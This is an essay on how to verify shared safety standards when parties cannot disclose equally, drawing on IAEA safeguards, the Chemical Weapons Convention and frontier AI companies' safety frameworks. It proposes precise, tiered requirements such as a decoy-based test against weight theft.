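# How to Check a Shared Safety Standard When the Parties Cannot Disclose Equally

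## Why one safety standard is hard to check across unequal parties

A shared safety standard is a rule that several states or companies accept in the same words. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties contain such rules, and since 2023 some companies that build the most capable AI models have published rules for themselves. Verification means checking whether each party (each state or company bound by the standard) follows the rule. Verifiers depend heavily on what the parties reveal, and parties differ a lot in their disclosure capacity, which is how much each is able and allowed to show about its own conduct, given its secrets, institutions and staff.

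Nuclear safeguards are a simple example. They are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nuclear material stays out of weapons, and they require most states to report all such material on their territory. Suppose three states comply with this duty, but none can prove it the way a large, open state with an experienced regulator could. The first runs an enrichment plant and keeps its centrifuge designs secret from commercial rivals and from anyone who might copy them to make a bomb. The second opened its nuclear regulator last year, and although the accounts arrive on time, nobody outside has yet seen the regulator catch an operator's mistake. The third is a small island whose only nuclear material is depleted uranium shielding in a hospital, and the one official who would write the report also runs radiation protection for the whole country.

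### The norm and the evidence for it

A shared standard can cover both the norm, which is what a party must do (in this case, report everything), and the evidence of compliance, which is what a party must show to give others grounds to believe it has done so. People who call for "the same standard for everyone" often mean both, but parties held to the same norm may not be able to disclose the same evidence.

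How much evidence a verifier needs to reach a given level of confidence depends on the party. An afternoon's visit and a set of scales might be enough for the hospital shielding. The enrichment plant needs cameras, seals, material accounts and repeated sampling because, unlike a block of shielding, it could make weapons material. If the verifier demanded the plant's paperwork from the island, the island would fail despite complying fully, and the verifier would learn almost nothing by accepting the island's paperwork from the plant.

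If the evidence can vary between parties, each party can argue that its own case is special, and with enough exceptions nobody can compare one record with another. The best available answer is probably to fix the question the evidence must settle and the confidence it must reach, and to let only the means of getting there vary. But confidence can't be measured directly, so designers end up arguing about proxies, namely which duties belong in a common minimum and which should rise in tiers with what a party does.

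### Three systems that face the problem

The IAEA, founded in 1957, bases its safeguards mainly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. According to the IAEA brochure *IAEA Safeguards*, each party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under the agency's verification. Many states add an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. States with little or no nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the duties. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty offer only selected facilities for checking, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept checks on specified items. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025,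 according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires every party, including great powers, to give up chemical weapons and destroy any it has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) assesses what states declare and sends inspectors to military and industrial sites to check that the declarations are accurate. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025) lists four states outside the treaty (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) and counts 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states by August 2025. The treaty binds governments, but private firms hold many of the chemicals, so each state needs domestic legislation and a National Authority, which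 carries out the convention at home and reports to the OPCW.

Frontier safety frameworks are much younger. A framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. Most companies adopted the idea through a promise made at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized their geographic spread, with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American firms.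 Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Four more companies have since joined. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen.

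The Seoul commitments are voluntary and provide for no inspector. The text, reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI governance documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies withhold from the public anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments. They need only explain how outsiders take part in scrutiny, "if at all". Some of this has since become law in California, where Senate Bill 53, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

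### Declarations, correct and complete

The two treaty systems begin with a declaration, which is a party's formal report of what it holds or does. A company's published account of its own models plays a similar role. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiers work this way because it is usually far easier to show that something exists than to show that it exists nowhere. A declaration gives inspectors a limited list of claims to test, and the verifier then searches separately for anything the list leaves out.

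A party's declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the party had to declare. The IAEA compares its material accounting to a bank audit, in which inspectors check a facility's books against the state's reports and confirm that the material is physically there. This kind of audit can establish correctness to a high degree, but it will not find material that the state never declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, but in 1991 the IAEA uncovered a hidden weapons programme there, after two decades of concentrating on the material that states had declared.

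Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. In January 2016 the OPCW verified that all the declared weapons were gone, but it was never able to verify that the declaration was accurate and complete. The OPCW now considers it confirmed that the former government continually tried to mislead it about the extent of the programme.

The IAEA's yearly safeguards conclusions differ even among states with the same basic obligation. At the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which also covers whether their declarations were complete. For another 92, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion for the remaining 15.

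### Three obstacles to disclosure

A party that complies may still fail to show it, and the reason matters because the remedies differ.

Secrecy is the obstacle when a party has the relevant facts but cannot share them without exposing something else. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could use to attack his regime. The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on how much the inspector learns beyond the point at issue. A method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing more would involve no tradeoff. The remedy is therefore to narrow what the inspector sees, for instance through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets.

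Parties also differ in institutional maturity. A party may submit its reports, but if the body that writes them has no track record, or no legal power to make a factory tell it the truth, an outsider cannot judge how much weight they deserve. According to the OPCW, of the 24 states in the United Nations conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 have comprehensive laws to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, five have partial laws and five have none. Two of the five with none are outside the convention. Confidentiality rules would not help the other three, which need legislation and then years in which inspectors check the new authority's work directly and see whether it finds errors by itself.

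The hospital island has nothing to protect, and its official may be perfectly honest, but it lacks the hours, records or training to fill in the forms. The solution is help and simpler forms. The IAEA's COMPASS programme tailors assistance to the needs of national safeguards authorities; Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined a new cycle in 2024.

Real parties often have more than one of these problems, and they have an incentive to claim whichever one brings the mildest response. A state that is concealing something would rather look short-staffed. A verifier that treats every gap as a training need will send instructors to a party that is deliberately withholding information, while one that assumes concealment will punish an island state that is only short-staffed.

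### Why silence is ambiguous

A party that reports nothing may have nothing to report, be unable to report, or be hiding something, and these can look identical from outside.

The 15 states for which the IAEA drew no conclusion in 2024 all had small quantities protocols with the original 1974 wording. The agency's Board of Governors decided in 2005 that this wording was a weakness in the system, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that keep it. The IAEA is not accusing these states of anything, since many may have almost no nuclear material, but it lacks the means to confirm that. The protocols have also covered very different countries. Limited reporting from Fiji would hardly have meant the same thing as limited reporting from Saudi Arabia, which has plans for nuclear power. Fiji replaced its original text in 2024, and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol altogether the same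 year.

Companies leave similar gaps. Six of the original Seoul signatories are missing from the list of twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The reason is not clear from their absence alone. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company might hold that it had no model that qualified. It might also have lacked people to write a framework, preferred not to commit itself, or published something that the compilers of the list did not count.

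Evidence can also become unavailable after a party has declared its material. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board, says that the agency could not verify certain material in Ukraine because of conditions outside Ukraine's control, and that it had found no sign of a proliferation concern there. The statement attributes the agency's inability to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium to a "persistent lack of cooperation". Iran, in a February 2026 reply that the IAEA (2026) quotes, instead cited acts of aggression against it and argued that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". The uranium remains unverified whichever explanation is correct.

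Silence is evidence of concealment only if honest parties stay silent less often than parties with something to hide. Suppose, with invented figures, that parties with something to hide stay silent 60 percent of the time and honest parties 5 percent. Silence then multiplies the odds of concealment by twelve (60 divided by 5). If honest parties are so short of staff that they also stay silent 60 percent of the time, the multiplier is one, and the verifier learns nothing from silence. Spending money to help honest parties report therefore also improves detection, because it makes any remaining silence more suspicious.

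### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, measure its radiation and send samples to a laboratory, and they can measure chemical stockpiles in tons. The risk from an AI model has no comparable unit. One Anthropic threshold included in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Two careful evaluators could apply either standard honestly and reach different results. Only nine of the twelve companies the paper covers set capability thresholds, and only seven address drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. If testers don't do this, a low score may only reflect a weak test.

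Computing hardware is AI's closest equivalent to uranium because it is physical and finite. But counting chips does not show what a developer ran on them, and better algorithms can get more capability out of the same hardware. Harack and colleagues judged that rules about the computations inside data centres could not be verified with present arrangements, though they thought a few years of serious work could change that.

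A legislature can order a company to disclose information and a court can enforce the order, which is more than the IAEA can do to a government. But the companies that signed the Seoul commitments answer to different governments. If a company shares information that is too sensitive to publish, it chooses which "trusted actors" receive it, and the obvious candidate is its home government. That would be the US government for Anthropic and the Chinese government for Zhipu.ai. The commitments create no body with a right to see both companies' information.

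## Writing requirements that mean the same for every party

The first step in designing a shared standard is to write requirements that two people working independently would apply the same way, given the same evidence. Even an inspector who could see inside both Anthropic and Zhipu.ai would need such requirements. A rule like "Keep dangerous models secure" is too vague, because every company and every inspector can interpret "secure" differently.

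A requirement that means the same for every party has a unit, a threshold, a deadline and a test. The unit is what people count, such as kilograms or successful break-ins. The threshold is the number at which a duty starts or a party fails. The deadline needs a starting event as well as a length, since "within 30 days" is no use if the party can choose when the 30 days began. The test is the procedure for measuring the quantity, including who carries it out and how much error is allowed.

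Vague wording does more damage when parties disclose unequally. An open company and a secretive one can both interpret a vague rule in their own favor and report that they complied, but outsiders can see and object to only the open company's interpretation.

### How the nuclear and chemical systems do it

Nuclear inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity, which the IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Counting the isotope instead of the metal lets one number cover every such mixture. Uranium enriched to 20 percent contains 25 kg of uranium-235 in 125 kg of metal, while uranium enriched to 90 percent contains the same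 amount in about 28 kg. The figure is higher for material that is harder to use, up to 20 tons for depleted uranium. If the island hospital's shielding weighs 50 kg, it is one four-hundredth of a significant quantity.

The deadlines come from estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. Inspectors need to notice a theft sooner when the material takes less time to convert. An inspection plan can also set a number for the test, for example by requiring inspectors to count fresh fuel assemblies and check enough of them to have a 50 percent chance of catching a gross defect.

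These figures are deliberately the same for every party. When the IAEA wrote its criteria for inspecting facilities, between 1988 and 1995, it assumed that any state might have the plants needed to turn diverted material into a weapon. It now adapts its inspection effort to each state, but 8 kg of plutonium is still one significant quantity everywhere. The figure is a convention that allows for manufacturing losses and differs from the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors can use the same approximate number without settling every question about bomb physics.

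Inspectors use the significant quantity to help decide how closely to look, but states must report smaller amounts too. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses thresholds to determine what a state must declare. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, which the OPCW describes by how useful the chemicals are for weapons and for peaceful industry. The convention's Verification Annex sets the threshold amounts.

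| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Example | A state declares a site that in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly a weapon, with little or no peaceful purpose | Sarin | makes 100 grams or more for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals |
| 2 | Usable for making weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 ton, depending on the chemical |
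| 3 | Usable for making weapons, but produced commercially in large quantities | Phosgene | makes more than 30 tons |

The 100-gram allowance does not cover work on protection against chemical weapons, and states must declare that work at any quantity. Declarations of the past year's activity are due within 90 days of the year's end. A state-owned plant that admits no visitors and a listed company that publishes its accounts can both work out whether they made 30 tons of phosgene. The drawback is that production just below a threshold goes undeclared, so a plant that makes 29 tons has nothing to declare. The convention partly makes up for this because the ban itself has no threshold, and making even a gram of phosgene for use as a weapon is illegal.

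### Twelve companies with their own thresholds

AI companies each choose their own unit and threshold, though their safety frameworks cover many of the same topics. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve frameworks published by December 2025 include safeguards for deployment, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. The companies agree less on thresholds, as these for help in making biological or chemical weapons show.

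| Company | Who receives the help | How much help counts | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
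| Microsoft ("high" level) | People of medium skill, for known threats | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Other means, since the model must "uniquely enable" the attack |

A model could give novices dangerous help that nobody could get in 2021 but that a rival's free model now gives too. It would probably cross OpenAI's threshold. It would probably stay under Meta's, because it does not uniquely enable anything. Both companies could test it honestly, get identical results and report opposite conclusions.

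SaferAI, a French non-profit, has examined the wording in more detail. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) covered a round of its ratings, and a fuller study followed in 2026. SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent if its coverage was exemplary. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than optional ones ("we may consider").

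Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54 percent, three times the median, which means that much of the better wording already exists in some competitor's document. The ceiling was 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for risk analysis, the group that includes thresholds. SaferAI suggests that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries but mostly haven't, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

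Numbers were rare. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on quantitative capability thresholds, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI came closest to defining a proper unit, in its threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold if a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months.

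Most frameworks used discretionary wording about pausing, and some became looser between versions. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold using the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI research progress. The next version of its framework compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no multiple.

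SaferAI also found several companies measuring themselves against competitors. One example is Meta's "uniquely enable" wording. Another is Anthropic's policy at the time, which allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. If several companies have such clauses, the first to relax its safeguards allows the rest to relax theirs, all without breaking a rule. Relative thresholds are especially hard to verify when parties disclose unequally, because checking one company requires information about its rivals that they may keep secret.

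The scores have limits, most of which SaferAI states. They cover only published frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document can outscore a careful one with a thin document. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, despite having promised to share evaluation results. (The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the companies themselves.) A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 percent. Scoring also took judgement. One researcher scored each criterion first and others reviewed the result, so the figures do not show how often two people working separately would agree. The frameworks have also changed since the assessment. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's version 2.2, which the company replaced in February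 2026.

I would trust the quoted wording more than the exact percentages. Anyone can read "may notify" and see that it binds nobody.

### The case for flexible wording

Companies defend loose wording by saying that the science is young. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts", according to its framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that risk assessments will often be partly subjective, and that the company cannot always know in advance which protections a more advanced model will need. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "living document".

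Thresholds go out of date. The version log of Anthropic (2026) runs from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.3 in May 2026, and the May update revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger better. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document in August 2026, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the document's critical thresholds.

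But this is an argument for revising thresholds, and a company can revise a precise threshold as easily as a vague one. Precision also makes the revision visible. When a company replaces "a doubling" with "historical rates", outsiders can at least see what it gave up. A rewrite just as the rule starts to bind is harder to judge, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company has learned something or is loosening the rule. A dated list of changes with reasons helps, as does keeping the old threshold in force for models already in testing.

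OpenAI's experience also shows that a fairly concrete threshold can work before the science is settled. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI made the finding itself, and "many" and "well-protected" are open to interpretation, but an outside tester would know roughly what to try.

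The immaturity of the science doesn't explain all the vagueness either. It may excuse a company for not knowing how much help with a pathogen is too much, but it has no bearing on whether xAI calls the police or why Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The companies have a better case for keeping capability thresholds vague, because a precise benchmark can measure the wrong thing and developers can train models to do well on it. A sensible compromise is a numerical threshold with an expiry date, plus a duty to report any evidence that it no longer reflects the danger.

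Competition is a separate argument. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every leading developer does and a company that slows down alone falls behind. This is a reason to make a promise conditional, but a conditional promise can still be specific. For example, anyone can check the condition in "We will pause if these four named companies have accepted the same rule."

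OpenAI has since proposed shared rules of this kind, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before taking models past agreed limits. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity would supply a unit, but its scores are comparable only if every company tests on the same text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check.

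### Rewriting one commitment

One requirement in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is a good candidate for rewriting. It applies to models that have reached a "critical capability level", at which they could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. Before developing or deploying such a model further, the company must protect its weights from theft. The company meets this requirement if it reaches a recommended security level or if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Its examples of what could make security adequate include matching the protection of other models with similar capabilities, or a judgement that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on the company's internal judgement.

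The "adequate" route has no unit and no deadline, its threshold can depend on competitors, and the company marks its own work. A replacement could read like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> The first evaluation result at or above the alert threshold for a critical capability level starts a 90-day period. During that period, a tester approved by the verifier makes ten separate attempts to copy a decoy file, which the developer protects exactly as it protects the model's weights. Five attempts start from outside the developer's network and five from an ordinary employee's account. Each may last up to ten working days. The developer passes if all ten fail. It may not deploy the model externally until it passes, and if it has not passed after 90 days, it must also stop developing the model. The developer repeats the test every twelve months.

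The requirement now counts successful copies of the weights, with a threshold of zero, and no longer depends on what competitors do. A developer that wants to release its weights openly cannot meet the requirement by arguing that theft has become irrelevant. The decision to release openly needs a separate rule.

An open developer could publish the tester's whole report. A secretive developer could keep the report on its premises and let the tester send the verifier only the dates, the starting points and the ten results, with a code number in place of the model's name. The verifier would apply the same pass mark to both. Because of the decoy, the tester never handles the real weights, but must confirm that the decoy's protection is genuine and no stronger than usual.

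Ten failed attempts rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 26 percent. If each attempt independently had a 26 percent chance of success, the developer would still pass about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10). Thirty attempts would lower the 26 percent threshold to about 10 percent but take roughly three times as much work. Whoever writes the standard has to choose how many attempts to require, much as nuclear inspectors choose a detection probability.

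The new wording also has weaknesses. A ten-day test by hired testers gives little evidence of whether security would hold against a foreign intelligence service with years to spend, a threat that "adequate" security would in principle have covered. The starting event also still depends on the developer's judgment, because Google DeepMind sets its own alert thresholds and can move them if it judges that a model remains far from the critical level. A designer would have to rewrite that part in the same way, or a developer could avoid the test by ensuring that the starting event never occurs.

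Before adopting such a text, the designer can try it on two reviewers who work separately. Suppose each reads the same 20 case files and passes 16, and they reach the same verdict on 14. That is 70 percent agreement, but two reviewers who each passed 16 files at random would agree 68 percent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. The wording has barely guided the reviewers, and the six disputed files show where to start repairing it. The designer can also calculate kappa separately for open and secretive parties. If reviewers agree about the open ones and split over the rest, the requirement probably still depends on evidence that only open parties supply.

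## Choosing which duties all parties share and which vary

Even when everyone reads a requirement the same way, the designer has to decide who must meet it. A company with thousands of staff can host ten staged break-ins a year, but the same number might use up the security budget of a start-up with twelve employees. Most working systems combine a common minimum, which is a set of duties that every party owes, with tiered obligations, which vary with a party's activities, capacity or status.

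### The case for a common minimum

Some dangers depend on the least careful party. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The lowest stretch determines how badly the island floods, so building higher elsewhere doesn't help. Theft of model weights poses a similar problem. If twelve companies hold models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and eleven guard them well, a thief will go to the twelfth. Exempting the twelfth because it is small would waste much of what the others spend on security.

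Exemptions can also lead companies to move their activity to where it is exempt. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in countries with lighter rules, and an AI developer could move a training run to a subsidiary or a country in a lower tier.

Equal dignity is another reason to give all parties the same duties. India never joined the NPT, and a few months after its 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, defended them in an essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He objected to a system that let five countries keep weapons it denied to everybody else. The Chemical Weapons Convention is less open to this complaint because its ban applies equally to the United States and Fiji.

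A common minimum is also easier to enforce. Inspectors use one checklist, nobody argues about who belongs in which tier, and no party gains by staying just below a threshold. Some firms do stay below one in France, where labour law adds several duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusual number of firms just below 50.

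### The case for tiers

The first argument for tiers is that inspections and reports take staff time. An inspector who spends a day weighing a hospital's radiation shielding can't spend it at an enrichment plant, where a mistake could matter far more. Parties face the same trade-off internally. If a yearly compliance report takes two people six months, a large AI company can easily spare them, but a small one may give up either the report or the safety research they would otherwise have done.

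Tiers can also bring in parties that would refuse the full set of duties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries extra time. China and India still stayed out at first. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the phase-out. The extra time alone was apparently not enough to bring them in, but the protocol would have achieved much less without the two most populous countries.

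Finally, a rule that some parties cannot follow becomes less effective for everyone. If a third of the members lack the staff to file a form, they will be in breach every year, and a member that withholds the form deliberately will be hard to distinguish from them. Officials under pressure may also fill in the form with guesses, which is worse than leaving it blank.

### Four ways to draw the line

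Designers can base tiers on activity, capacity, time or legal status, and each choice creates a different problem for the verifier.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state makes annual declarations about "the relevant chemicals and facilities", a rule quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). A country with a large chemical industry therefore has far more to file than one with none. This ties the burden closely to the risk, provided someone knows what each country is actually doing.

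The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change bases some reporting duties on a country's capacity. Under rules from 2018, a developing country that needs flexibility can, for example, report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven. It must name the rule it is relaxing, describe what it lacks and estimate when it will meet the rule in full. The experts who review its report may not question whether it lacks the capacity, which avoids a humiliating argument about the competence of its statistics office but also lets a false claim stand.

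The Montreal Protocol varies the deadlines for meeting its duties. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg per person per year of the main controlled chemicals could delay its cuts by ten years. Industrialised countries had to end nearly all production and use of chlorofluorocarbons by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Both groups ended up with the same duty, which makes a delay easier to defend than a permanent exemption. Every party still had to report its production, imports and exports from the start, and those figures showed whether its use was below the 0.3 kg limit. In 1994 the parties decided that a country treated only provisionally as a developing country could lose that treatment by failing to report.

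The NPT bases its treatment of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on their legal status. These five states, all of which have nuclear weapons, have the widest freedom to keep material out of inspection. Their safeguards cover only selected facilities, under what Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly survey of nuclear disarmament, calls "voluntary offer" agreements. In its resulting conclusion, quoted in a Nuclear Engineering International report, the IAEA allows that some material in those facilities may have been "withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

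This arrangement can be defended only for the NPT's narrow purpose. Safeguards exist to catch a state that is acquiring its first bomb, and inspectors would learn little by showing that a country with thousands of warheads had not secretly made another. The same arrangement would not suit a rule meant to limit the total amount of weapons material, and in AI it would exempt the developers that already have the most dangerous models.

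A party's duties can also depend on its past promises. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, requires every member without nuclear arms to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It requires the stricter Additional Protocol only from members that had already adopted one voluntarily when the treaty took effect. A designer who expects to tighten the rules later should avoid this approach, because it gives parties a reason to delay accepting stricter checks.

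The Additional Protocol also shows what happens when each party picks its own tier. At the end of 2025, the Holy See, Andorra and Monaco had one in force. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, ten of the 64 states that have nuclear facilities but no nuclear arms did not, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Stricter checks place very little burden on the Holy See, so its consent is weak evidence of where the checks are most useful.

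### Does wide membership make an agreement shallow?

Political scientists call an agreement deep if it makes members do much more than they would have done anyway. A common theory holds that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, because each reluctant member pushes for terms closer to what it will accept. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a group could avoid this by starting with its most willing members and admitting others once the deeper rules were in place.

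Michael Gilligan (2004) challenged the theory in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* by showing that, for a large class of problems, the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must set its policy at the same level. If members can take on different levels, a reluctant newcomer can do a little while the others continue to do a lot.

In a hypothetical example, three companies are each deciding how many outside safety tests to accept per year. Company A would accept up to ten, B up to eight and C up to two.

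| Agreement | Tests for A, B and C | Total tests | Lowest number at any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only, same duty | 8, 8, 0 | 16 | 0 |
| All three, same duty | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| All three, different duties | 10, 8, 2 | 20 | 2 |

If every company must accept the same number of tests, admitting C cuts the total from 16 to 6. This is the trade-off the older theory predicts. If duties can differ, admitting C doesn't reduce the number of tests the other companies accept, and the total rises to 20.

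The last column matters where the danger depends on the weakest party, as with Hirshleifer's sea wall. Under the different duties, C, the weakest company, still runs two tests, the same number as under the shallow common agreement. More effort by A and B cannot make up for this, so C needs to run more tests, perhaps with A and B paying for them, much as the ozone fund paid for poorer countries' new equipment.

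Which duties all parties should share depends partly on how the danger adds up across them. The common minimum should require every company whose model would be dangerous if stolen to protect its weights, since one theft is enough to create the danger. Research into how models fail is closer to a cumulative effort, because one company's published findings can help the others, so a richer company can reasonably owe more of it.

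Even in the additive case, A's limit of ten may depend on what its rivals do. If A accepts ten tests while C accepts two, C may release its models faster and take A's customers, and A may then accept only two. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its own promise to pause. Companies also have a motive to understate what they can accept. If a low limit brings a lighter duty, B will also claim a limit of two, and the verifier has to find out which companies cannot do more. A system of tiers therefore needs a fact about each party that somebody can check, beyond the party's own account of its willingness.

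### The Chemical Weapons Convention's mixed design

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a minimum for all parties and adds duties that depend on each party's activities. The OPCW divides the laws and institutions a state needs into seven "initial measures", which every state party must adopt, and additional measures for states that have chemical industry to declare.

The common duties come largely from Article VII of the convention. Each state must forbid people on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states, and back the ban with criminal penalties that also cover its own citizens abroad. It must also have a National Authority. These duties require a parliament, some lawyers and an office, so a country with no chemical plants can meet them.

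A criminal ban on chemical weapons is useful even in a country with no chemical industry, because the people who make such weapons can travel. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia two years earlier, and investigators later found traces of the nerve agent there. If a group like this set up in a country whose laws did not mention chemical weapons, the police might have nothing to charge it with until somebody died. A criminal ban is a weakest-link duty, which is a good reason to require it everywhere.

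States with declarable industry also need laws that make companies report what they produce and let international inspectors into private plants. Asking a state without such companies to write detailed reporting rules would take up scarce legal staff time and reveal nothing.

The convention also sets two thresholds for many plants. A state must declare any site that makes more than 30 tons of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, but the site is liable to routine inspection only above 200 tons. A site that makes 60 tons therefore takes up almost none of the inspectors' time, yet they know it exists and can see when it grows. Designers of other tiered standards can likewise set the reporting threshold well below the threshold for heavier duties.

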